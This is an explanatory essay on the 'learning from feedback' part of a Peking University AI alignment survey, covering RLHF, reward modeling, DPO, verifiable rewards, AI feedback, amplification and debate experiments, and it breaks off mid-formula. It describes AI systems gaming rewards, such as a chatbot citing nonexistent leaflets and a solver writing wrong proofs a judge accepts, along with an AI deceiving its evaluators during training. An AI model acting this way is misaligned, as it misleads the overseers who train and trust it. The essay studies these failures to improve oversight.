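# "Learning from Feedback" in the Peking University Survey of AI Alignment

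## The survey and its four-part division of AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. "AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey", by Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University and other institutions, is a long review of alignment research that first appeared in October 2023. It divides the research into four categories. One of them, learning from feedback, covers ways of judging what an AI system does and using those judgements to train it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a chatbot's answers and developers use the comparisons to train the chatbot. The category also includes scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily or cheaply evaluate.

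The other categories are learning under distribution shift, assurance and governance. What counts as learning from feedback depends a good deal on what the survey puts in those three, so the category makes little sense without them.

### Versions and readers

The authors posted six versions of the survey on the preprint server arXiv between 30 October 2023 and 4 April 2025. *ACM Computing Surveys* published a shorter version online on 21 November 2025 under a new title, "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey". The journal version has 38 pages, while the fifth preprint version has more than 50 before its bibliography. The journal version keeps the four-part division and describes it in the abstract.

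The preprint also changed in substance, and learning from feedback was still growing as a category during the revisions. Version 5 (its pages still print "v4") has a section on weak-to-strong generalization, the finding that a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels and do better than those labels. The section cites papers from 2024, so the first version cannot have included it in this form.

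They announced the survey in a LessWrong post, *AI Alignment*, where they said it was meant for AI researchers who might not know the current work on alignment. They had relied mainly on academic papers but had also included some forum posts, and they asked readers to tell them about missing references and misstatements. One reader liked the survey, called it "a grab bag of things" and praised the part on scalable oversight. That is a fair description of the coverage, which ranges from robots that learn by watching people to international agreements on AI, but they did have a plan for organizing these topics.

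### The alignment cycle

Ji and colleagues arrange their four categories in a loop, which they call the alignment cycle. It starts from alignment requirements, where developers specify the properties they want in a system, the settings in which they want them, and how they could measure them. For example, "The chatbot should decline to state doses of prescription drugs in at least 99 of 100 test conversations" is specific enough to qualify, whereas "The chatbot should be safe" is too vague.

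Developers then train a system to meet the requirements. They and others examine the result in tests and in use. They may find, for example, that the rule about doses makes the system refuse to help nurses, or parents who are holding the bottle but cannot read the label. The developers then rewrite the rule and use the new version in the next round of training. The authors expect people to repeat this until the system is aligned well enough, and they want every standard in the loop to stay open to revision.

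In the survey, forward alignment is the half of the loop in which developers train a system to meet stated requirements. It consists of learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. Backward alignment is the other half, which involves checking and governing systems and revising the requirements based on the results. It consists of assurance and governance.

Assurance means finding out whether a system is aligned. Its methods include safety evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and interpretability research, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. Governance means making and enforcing rules, and the survey includes company policies and outside audits here as well as laws. According to the survey, both are needed because tests leave out much of the complexity of the real world, so assurance alone cannot give full confidence in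 a system.

Assurance and governance, the "backward" half of the loop, take place before, during and after training, and continue after release. The word "backward" can suggest that they begin only when training ends, but the survey rejects that reading several times. A company can assess a chatbot's risks before writing any code, again before training and again before release, and then keep monitoring it. During training, a red team can attack a half-finished version one day, and the training team can add the successful attacks to its data the next. Interpretability tools can help people while they are giving feedback.

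The survey is not quite consistent about when assurance takes place. In version 5, the chapter on assurance opens with a definition that places the work after systems "are actually trained or deployed", a reading the survey had earlier ruled out. The earlier statement is probably the one to go by, because it appears in both the main text and the caption to the diagram of the cycle, and it fits what developers do.

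Forward and backward alignment differ in purpose but overlap in time. Even purpose does not separate them cleanly. The assurance chapter, which belongs to backward alignment, covers machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Because unlearning changes the model, it might be expected under forward alignment instead. According to the survey, each category was also meant to correspond to specific practices at specific stages of a system's life, which is hard to reconcile with two categories that run through all the stages.

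### Four objectives that do not match the four categories

The requirements at the start of the cycle draw on four broad objectives, which the authors shorten to RICE:

- Robustness: the system works as intended in varied conditions, including under attack.
- Interpretability: people can understand its decisions and reasoning, and it does not conceal them.
- Controllability: people can direct the system and can intervene when they need to, for instance to shut it down.
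- Ethicality: the system respects the norms and values of human society.

*对齐的理论、技术与评估(Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*, a 21-page account in Chinese by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), likewise starts from four key objectives. In the long survey, the authors compare RICE with an earlier standard for AI assistants, "helpful, honest and harmless", and say they wanted to add controllability and robustness to that standard. They treat each of the four objectives as a means to a system that does what people intend and value.

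The four categories do not match the four objectives one to one. The objectives describe a finished system, while the categories describe kinds of work, and one piece of work can serve several objectives at once. For each line of research, the survey marks which objectives it serves mainly and which to a lesser degree. The selection below includes two kinds of training that belong to learning under distribution shift. Adversarial training adds inputs designed to make the system fail, and cooperative training puts the system among other agents so that it learns to work with them.

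| Line of work | Category | Main objectives | Lesser objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Learning from feedback | Controllability, ethicality | Robustness |
| Adversarial training | Learning under distribution shift | Robustness | Controllability |
| Cooperative training | Learning under distribution shift | Robustness, ethicality | None |
| Red teaming | Assurance | Robustness, ethicality | Controllability |
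| Tests for extreme risks | Assurance | Controllability | Interpretability, ethicality |
| Government regulation | Governance | All four | None |

Every category includes at least one entry with ethicality as a main objective. Controllability comes closest to being specific to learning from feedback, since the survey marks it as a main objective of RLHF and of every method listed under scalable oversight. But it is also the main objective of tests for extreme risks, which belong to assurance. The survey marks every objective for every governance entry, so those entries aren't very informative.

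Ethicality also raises the question of whose intentions count. A chatbot that helps a poisoner is doing what its user wants. The survey treats such malicious use as a serious safety problem but a borderline case of alignment failure, because the system is aligned with the person using it.

### What separates the two kinds of training

Both halves of forward alignment change a system by training it, so the authors need some other way to tell them apart. They use the input, meaning whatever the system is responding to. Learning from feedback "takes an input-behavior pair as given" and asks only how to provide feedback on that pair and how to use it. Learning under distribution shift asks whether good behaviour survives when the inputs differ from those in training. (The "distribution" is the mix of cases a system meets, and how often it meets each.)

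Suppose a pharmacy chain is training a chatbot to answer customers. The developers have a question about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and two answers from the chatbot. Learning from feedback covers what they do next. They have to decide whether a pharmacist should judge the answers or a customer is good enough. The judge might pick the better answer, score each one, or write a model answer for the chatbot to imitate. Another AI system might look up the drug interactions for the judge. The developers also have to decide how the judgment should change the chatbot. They can work on all of this without asking where the question came from or whether real customers will ask anything like it.

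Ji and colleagues include a system's internal reasoning in its "behaviour", so a judge with the tools to inspect that reasoning could give feedback on it too.

Once the chatbot goes live, customers write in half-sentences and ask about three illnesses at once, and a few pretend to be doctors to get an answer they should not have. Even if the pharmacists judged every training answer correctly, the chatbot may behave badly because nobody gave it feedback on cases like these. The survey places this problem in its second category and describes two broad remedies. Developers can change the training procedure so that the system relies on patterns that hold across several sets of data, or they can widen the training data so that it better resembles the world.

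A system can sometimes change its own inputs, which the survey calls auto-induced distribution shift. The survey's example is a recommender system, software that chooses what a user sees next. Its choices can alter what users like, and their altered tastes then influence its later choices. The pharmacy's chatbot could cause a similar shift if it soothed every worry. Customers who wanted soothing would come back and the others would stop using it, until the questions it received no longer resembled the ones in training.

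The fixed-input rule sorts questions more clearly than it sorts projects, because most projects raise questions of both kinds. Suppose the pharmacy's red team writes two hundred trick questions and the developers add them to the training set. Choosing the questions is adversarial training, which the survey places under distribution shift, while judging the chatbot's replies is learning from feedback. On a strict reading, choosing which questions to collect falls outside learning from feedback, although nobody can run RLHF without collecting some.

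Each of the two kinds of training has a corresponding kind of failure. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the designers wanted. For example, if the pharmacists marked the chatbot's answers in a hurry and favoured those that cite a patient leaflet, the chatbot could learn to raise its marks by citing leaflets, including some that do not exist. The fault lies in the feedback, and anyone who looked up the leaflets cited in the training answers would find the problem without waiting for new customers.

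Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system whose behaviour looked right in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. This time the pharmacists mark carefully, but the customers in the training questions all happen to be right about their medicines. Agreeing with the customer and telling the truth therefore earn the same marks, and even careful marking cannot reveal which of the two the chatbot has learned to do. After release, a customer writes that it is fine to double the next dose after missing one, and the chatbot agrees in clear, friendly prose. The chatbot is still skilled, unlike one that breaks down when someone writes to it in Portuguese, which is ordinary incompetence. The survey's discussion of distribution shift focuses mainly on skilled systems with the wrong goal.

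The survey's larger worry is similar. A system trained on human approval might learn to do what people really want, or it might learn to get approval by any means, and nobody can tell which while both score perfectly in training. The survey adds that a system may deceive its evaluators during training. Seeking approval would then earn more reward than doing the job, and the problem would start in the feedback, before any change of inputs. This may be why the survey claims only an approximate match between its two training categories and the more familiar categories of outer alignment (whether the training objective is the right one) and inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues it).

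## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the category's central case

Ji and colleagues break learning from feedback into an AI system, the feedback it receives and, in some cases, a proxy. The feedback comes from advisors, who may be people, other AI systems, or people with AI help. A proxy is a model trained on the feedback to stand in for the advisors. The system can learn directly from the feedback or from the proxy.

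RLHF mostly uses a proxy for direct human feedback. At the pharmacy chain, pharmacists would compare a few thousand pairs of answers. The developers would train a reward model to predict which answer a pharmacist would prefer, then train the chatbot on that model's scores. They would do this mainly because training can require scores for millions of answers, more than any pharmacist can read. According to the survey, a separate reward model cut the amount of human interaction by a factor of about a thousand when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots in 2017. However, the chatbot picks up the reward model's mistakes as well as the pharmacists'.

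### Four types of feedback

The survey defines feedback as "information given to the AI system to align it with human intent". This definition is broad enough to cover a correction that a customer types during a conversation, because the survey includes ways in which a system adapts after release. It treats the system as a black box and sorts feedback into four types by the form in which it reaches the system.

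| Type | What the pharmacist supplies | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The correct tag for a question, such as "refer to a doctor" | It is unambiguous | It leaves out the reasons, and nobody can label every situation in a complex task |
| Reward | A score for one answer, or a rule that computes the score | Nobody has to know the best answer in advance | Good scoring rules are hard to write, and a system can exploit bad ones |
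| Demonstration | A model answer | It uses the pharmacist's expertise without turning it into rules | It fails when the task exceeds the pharmacist's skill |
| Comparison | A choice between two answers | People can compare answers quickly even when they cannot score them | It hides how much better one answer is |

For chatbots, labels and demonstrations overlap. An example answer demonstrates how to reply, but it also gives the correct output for an input, as a label does, and developers train on it the same way whichever they call it. The difference is clearer in robotics, where a robot may have to learn from a video of a human hand, and somebody first has to work out which robot movements correspond to each frame.

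*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) also lists corrections and written comments as separate types of feedback, and describes a trade-off between how much a piece of feedback conveys and how easily people can give it. Choosing between two answers takes seconds but conveys at most one bit. A comment like "correct, but it would frighten a pregnant customer" conveys a lot, but developers have trouble turning it into a score.

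*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) links the types of feedback by treating each as a choice that depends on a reward function, a measure of what the person wants that is hidden from the system. Interpreting the choice requires knowing what else the person could have chosen and what each option would mean for the system's behaviour. The method then assumes that the person usually, though not always, picks the option with the higher reward.

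Switching off a robot is a choice of this kind, because the person could have left it on. The robot can infer that the person preferred an immediate stop to whatever it was about to do, and it can avoid similar plans in future. A demonstration is also a choice of this kind, made from all the things the person could have demonstrated.

Developers often have to guess what those alternatives were. If a pharmacist writes a model answer without a link to the patient leaflet, the system may infer that she dislikes links, when her software had no button for adding one. Combining several types of feedback might correct some of these errors, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) notes that each type may add its own biases.

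### RLHF step by step

RLHF starts from a language model that has learned to predict text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, making those answers more probable. This stage uses no proxy, so a full RLHF project uses both of the survey's routes.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and human evaluators choose the one they prefer. They can compare single actions, the states that result, or whole sequences of behaviour, but with chatbots they usually compare complete answers. Each choice covers the whole answer, so evaluators may prefer an answer that gives a wrong drug dose if it is otherwise much clearer than the other.

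The developers now turn to preference modeling, which means inferring from these choices what the evaluators want. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

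Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their hidden scores. An unknown reward function $r^*$ assigns these scores, so $s_1 = r^*(x,y_1)$ and $s_2 = r^*(x,y_2)$. The left side, $p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, is the probability that an evaluator prefers the first answer. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$ converts any number into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, their difference is 1, and the evaluator prefers the first answer with a probability of about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference between the scores matters.

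Nobody can observe $r^*$. The developers therefore train a reward model $r_\theta$ to approximate it, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. They look for the parameters that make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of recorded comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer the evaluator chose, $y_l$ is the one the evaluator rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. The logarithm is natural. If the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, the pair's loss is 0.31 when the evaluator chose the first and 1.31 when the evaluator chose the second.

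The theory of Jeon and colleagues also reduces to Bradley–Terry when a person chooses between two outputs, with a suitable setting for how reliably people choose. In the full theory, the system keeps several hypotheses about the reward and updates their probabilities. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a pharmacist valuing brevity and to her valuing completeness, and each hypothesis gives the favoured answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. If she picks the short answer, the probability that she values brevity rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If she does so again with another pair, it rises to 0.88. This calculation is usually impractical for large models, so RLHF uses the single reward model that fits the choices best, which gives a score but no indication of how uncertain the score is.

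According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one limitation of current methods is that they often learn what correlates with people's preferences instead of what causes them. Even the model that best fits the preference data may therefore make correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

(Two of the terms in the survey's account of preferences are the wrong way round. It defines "object preference" as a preference over a set of labels for each instance, and "label preference" as one over the objects themselves, with a citation to Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Preference Learning*. In their chapter, predicting how a given customer would rank a fixed list of holiday apartments is a label-ranking problem, and learning to order search results is an object-ranking problem. The slip does not affect the formulas.)

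In the last stage, the developers train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for reward. The chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the chatbot can change in one update. The developers try to maximize:

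$$\mathcal{J}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}},\,y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The chatbot, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$, and the fine-tuned model from the first stage gives the same answer with probability $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$. $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$ is a sample of the text from the model's original training. The developers choose the numbers $\beta$ and $\eta$.

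The first term in the brackets is the reward. The term with $\beta$ penalizes the chatbot for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. People call it the KL penalty because its average is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the chatbot has become ten times as likely as the fine-tuned model to give some answer, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.23 points. The last term, with $\eta$, rewards the chatbot for continuing to predict ordinary text well, which helps it keep its general abilities.

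The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. The reward model learned from the fine-tuned model's answers and tends to be least accurate on unfamiliar ones, which the chatbot starts to produce as it is trained toward higher scores. So the reward model faces a distribution shift of its own, even if the customers' questions stay fixed. Developers usually respond by collecting new comparisons partway through training.

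### What comparisons lose

A reward model can fit its comparisons perfectly and still favour the option with the lower average value. In the survey's example, action A always yields a value of 1, while action B yields 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 4. A wins 60% of the comparisons, which favour the option with the higher median (1 for A, 0 for B). A Bradley–Terry model that cannot distinguish B's good cases from its bad ones therefore scores A higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and a system trained on those scores will choose A. More comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

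The example comes from Casper and colleagues, but in their version the evaluators recognize B's value of 10 in 40% of examples and overlook it in the other 60%. In the survey's version, B actually fails 60% of the time, and the evaluators judge every case correctly. The arithmetic is the same, but the remedy is different. Better-informed evaluators would solve the original problem, whereas the survey's evaluators need a way to express how much they prefer B when it succeeds. They could give scores, though people are not very consistent at that, or move a slider to show the strength of each preference, which researchers have tried.

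The 60% and the 40% could also be groups of people. Most of the pharmacy's customers might slightly prefer answers without a list of side effects, while a minority badly need the list. The reward model would learn the majority's preference. Disagreement of some kind is common. Casper and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. Current methods generally treat this disagreement as noise.

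### Learning without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons but has no separate reward model. It depends on a mathematical result about the RLHF objective. If one leaves out the term with $\eta$, every reward function has a best possible policy (the chatbot's rule for choosing answers), and one can rearrange the formula for that policy to recover the reward:

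$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a quantity that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The developers can then put the chatbot's own probabilities where the reward model's scores used to be:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

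Minimizing this loss makes the winning answers more probable relative to the losing ones than they were under the fine-tuned model. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the chatbot's probabilities imply a two-thirds chance that an evaluator prefers the winner. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), DPO can match or beat RLHF with PPO on tasks such as summarization and is much simpler to run.

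The survey's scheme treats DPO as a case of the direct route. Casper and colleagues' definition of RLHF excludes it because it has no reward model. The broader category of learning from feedback is useful here because it groups DPO with RLHF that uses a reward model, and both start from the same data and aim at the same result.

But the two routes are more alike than they look. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a family of methods that model preferences implicitly, by training on the feedback itself. DPO works this way, with the chatbot serving as its own reward model. It therefore keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and would also rank A above B.

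Developers can also use the proxy, a reward model, without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the chatbot generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the chatbot on the highest-scoring answer.

### Rewards from checking answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which became central to reasoning models in 2025, needs no human preferences for some tasks. A program checks each answer against a known solution or a set of tests, and the result is the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a prominent example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

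DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The model answered each question 16 times. Each answer could earn two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct result and one for following the required format, which separated the reasoning from the final answer. In mathematics a rule checked the final answer, and in programming a compiler ran the code on test cases, but the reasoning itself was not scored.

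The training algorithm then scored each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring format, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right answers more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal.

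R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power.

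R1-Zero's output was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For the full R1, DeepSeek brought back much of what it had left out of R1-Zero. It began with thousands of worked examples in a conversational style. It added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. For general questions, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another of its models, which made this part reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It kept the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths so that the reward model would not learn to score answers higher for being long. It trained a second reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe". R1's training therefore used all four of the survey's types of feedback.

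DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says instead that preference rewards come late because reasoning skills are fragile at first, and the rewards become feasible only after earlier stages have made those skills solid. The two explanations are compatible, but DeepSeek's has the advantage of being based on a failure it observed.

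Checking an answer clearly has the form of feedback. According to the survey, rewards typically come from rules designed in advance, such as one that gives a simulated robot points for moving forward without wasting effort. An answer checker is the same sort of rule, and it needs no proxy. A compiler is an odd advisor, but the survey's list of possible advisors is open-ended.

It is less clear that DeepSeek's training fits the purpose in the definition, "to align it with human intent". The survey associates alignment more with a system's objectives than with its capabilities, and DeepSeek used its checkers to make a model better at reasoning. The company described only its later work on general questions as aligning the model with human preferences. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* likewise presents better reasoning as a use of reinforcement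 learning beyond alignment with human preferences. By contrast, *A survey of progress in LLM alignment*, by Miaomiao Ji (not Jiaming Ji), Wu and colleagues, covers rule-based and learned rewards together as parts of alignment.

If purpose determines what counts as feedback, the same program can count in one project and not in another. The pharmacy might train its chatbot with a script that checks its doses against a table. The script teaches the chatbot a skill if it cannot do the arithmetic, but corrects its aims if it can and raises the number to please customers who want a stronger dose. The developers may not know which is happening. It is probably more sensible to count the script as feedback either way, because it is as open to reward hacking as any other reward. For example, a script that checks only the final number will give full reward to a correct dose with a dangerous explanation.

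## Supervising AI whose work people cannot easily judge

If the pharmacy's chatbot writes a year-long treatment plan for a patient on nine medicines, a script can't check the plan against a table as it could a dose, and a pharmacist might need a day to check it. Ji and colleagues include scalable oversight in learning from feedback because of two problems with human judgment. It takes too long, since training slows drastically if people have to evaluate everything a system does. It also becomes unreliable on hard tasks, such as judging a summary of a book the evaluator hasn't read. A reward model reduces the amount of human evaluation needed, but it learns from the same unreliable judgments.

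Some of these methods replace the human judge, others help the judge, and one tries to change the AI system's incentives so that it gains nothing by fooling anyone. The survey presents them as promising directions that developers may not have put into general use.

### Feedback from AI

RLAIF keeps the RLHF procedure and changes the source of the feedback. The best-known version is constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. Chatbots trained with RLHF often dodged sensitive questions, which made them harmless but less useful. Bai and colleagues wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and used it as follows:

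1. The developers collect prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and the chatbot answers them.
2. The chatbot criticizes its own answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it.
3. The developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of new answers, and an AI model picks the one that fits a principle better.
5. The developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

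People still write the principles. In the original experiment, they also compared responses for helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced human feedback only on harmlessness.

In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared human feedback (RLHF) with AI feedback (RLAIF) on summarization. Human raters preferred both the RLAIF and the RLHF summaries to those of a fine-tuned baseline about 70% of the time, and they liked the two equally well. AI judges have since become common. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes developers as relying on expert labels, AI ratings or both wherever a program cannot easily check the answers.

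The survey discusses RLHF under policy learning, its heading for ways of training a system to act, but puts RLAIF under scalable oversight, even though the two procedures share most of their steps. It separates them because it introduces RLHF as a training technique and RLAIF as a response to that technique's limits: human evaluations are costly and sometimes wrong, and people may be unable to judge systems more capable than they are. Its umbrella term RLxF covers AI feedback and mixtures of human and AI feedback. RLAIF clearly reduces the cost of evaluation. Whether it also helps with work that people cannot easily judge depends on whether the AI judge knows more than the human evaluator it replaces.

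The classification also affects claims about current practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. That is plausible for methods such as debate, but if RLAIF counts, DeepSeek was using scalable oversight when it trained R1 on another model's judgments.

In the mixed form, a person decides with help from AI. In one project that the survey reviews, people supervised summaries of whole books by splitting each book into a tree of smaller summaries. In another, critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would have missed. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and they did better together than either did alone. But Elasky and colleagues note that AI critics sometimes invent problems,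 and that as models get larger, they become better critics but their own work becomes harder to criticize.

### Using each system to supervise the next

Iterated distillation and amplification, or iterated amplification for short, was proposed by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2018 and repeats this kind of teamwork. In the distillation step, for example, a pharmacist answers simple questions and the developers train a model to imitate her. In the amplification step, she takes on a harder question with many copies of the model, asking one to look up kidney doses and another to check for interactions. The developers then train a new model to imitate the whole team, give her copies of that model, and repeat the process.

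AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, works similarly. It plays against itself to find better moves than its first guesses, then trains on the results to improve those guesses. The rules of Go determine who won, but the pharmacist has no comparable way to know that her team has gone wrong.

The method therefore assumes that errors do not accumulate from round to round. If each round preserved 95% of what the pharmacist cared about, ten rounds would preserve about 60%. The method also assumes that she can divide the task into parts the copies can handle. To limit the risk, developers are supposed to use "narrow" training, which has the model imitate sensible individual steps or rewards it for taking them, rather than letting it pursue a distant outcome by any means it finds.

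Recursive reward modeling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses reward modeling instead of imitation. Developers train a first system by ordinary reward modeling on human feedback. That system helps people evaluate a second system's work on a harder task, the second helps them evaluate a third, and so on. The survey points out that RLHF amounts to this procedure without the recursion, which makes RLHF and scalable oversight look even less distinct.

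The practical advantage is that nobody has to demonstrate the task. The pharmacist doesn't need to know how to write the year-long plan if she can recognize a good one with help. The method assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The survey gives the example of an AI that designs a city. One helper assesses traffic, others help it by assessing details such as road width, and people use this help to judge the whole design. But some faults in a city appear only after people have lived there for years, and helpers that check road widths may not make those faults easier to see.

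### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then make statements for a fixed number of turns, and a judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. Since only one can win, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The pharmacist would no longer have to find the dangerous interaction in the treatment plan herself, because the opposing debater would gain by pointing it out.

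Debate works if arguing for the truth is generally easier than arguing for a falsehood. That may not be the case if the judge cannot follow the technical terms. A debater can also build an argument so long that its opponent knows there must be a flaw somewhere but cannot find it. Beth Barnes suggested cross-examination as a partial remedy. A debater may question an opponent's earlier claim and show the exchange to the judge, so the opponent cannot change its position unnoticed.

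*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

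Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Random guessing between the two options would score 50%, so people went from worse than chance to somewhat better. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one, and accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. A weighted vote among several people did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their test of that result gives a p-value of 1.0, so it doesn't support the claim.

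Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They gave programming problems and logic puzzles to five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed answers and also played a critic that could agree or disagree with them, while the weaker model judged the answers. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on debate.

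When debate helped, it was mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In training, approving a wrong answer does more harm than failing to reward a right one, which only wastes the answer, because the reward teaches the model to give the wrong answer again. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough to help a judge.

Very weak judges might do better when the models advising them don't debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two advising models worked through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this improved the results of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average, but made those of stronger judges about 3% worse. This counts somewhat against debate, because scalable oversight is supposed to help when the judge is much less capable than the AI.

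These experiments did not use the judges' decisions to train any model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a judge that did not have the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the solver's model also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that the solver lost.

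| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program with the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer-checking program, though the gain was only two percentage points. The more important result is probably that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

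The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. (DeepSeek had guarded against the same bias in R1's reward model.) Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may be too few for a good argument about something more complicated than a mathematics problem.

### When the gap in ability grows

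The judge in that experiment was only moderately weaker than the solver. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent, and rated them with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

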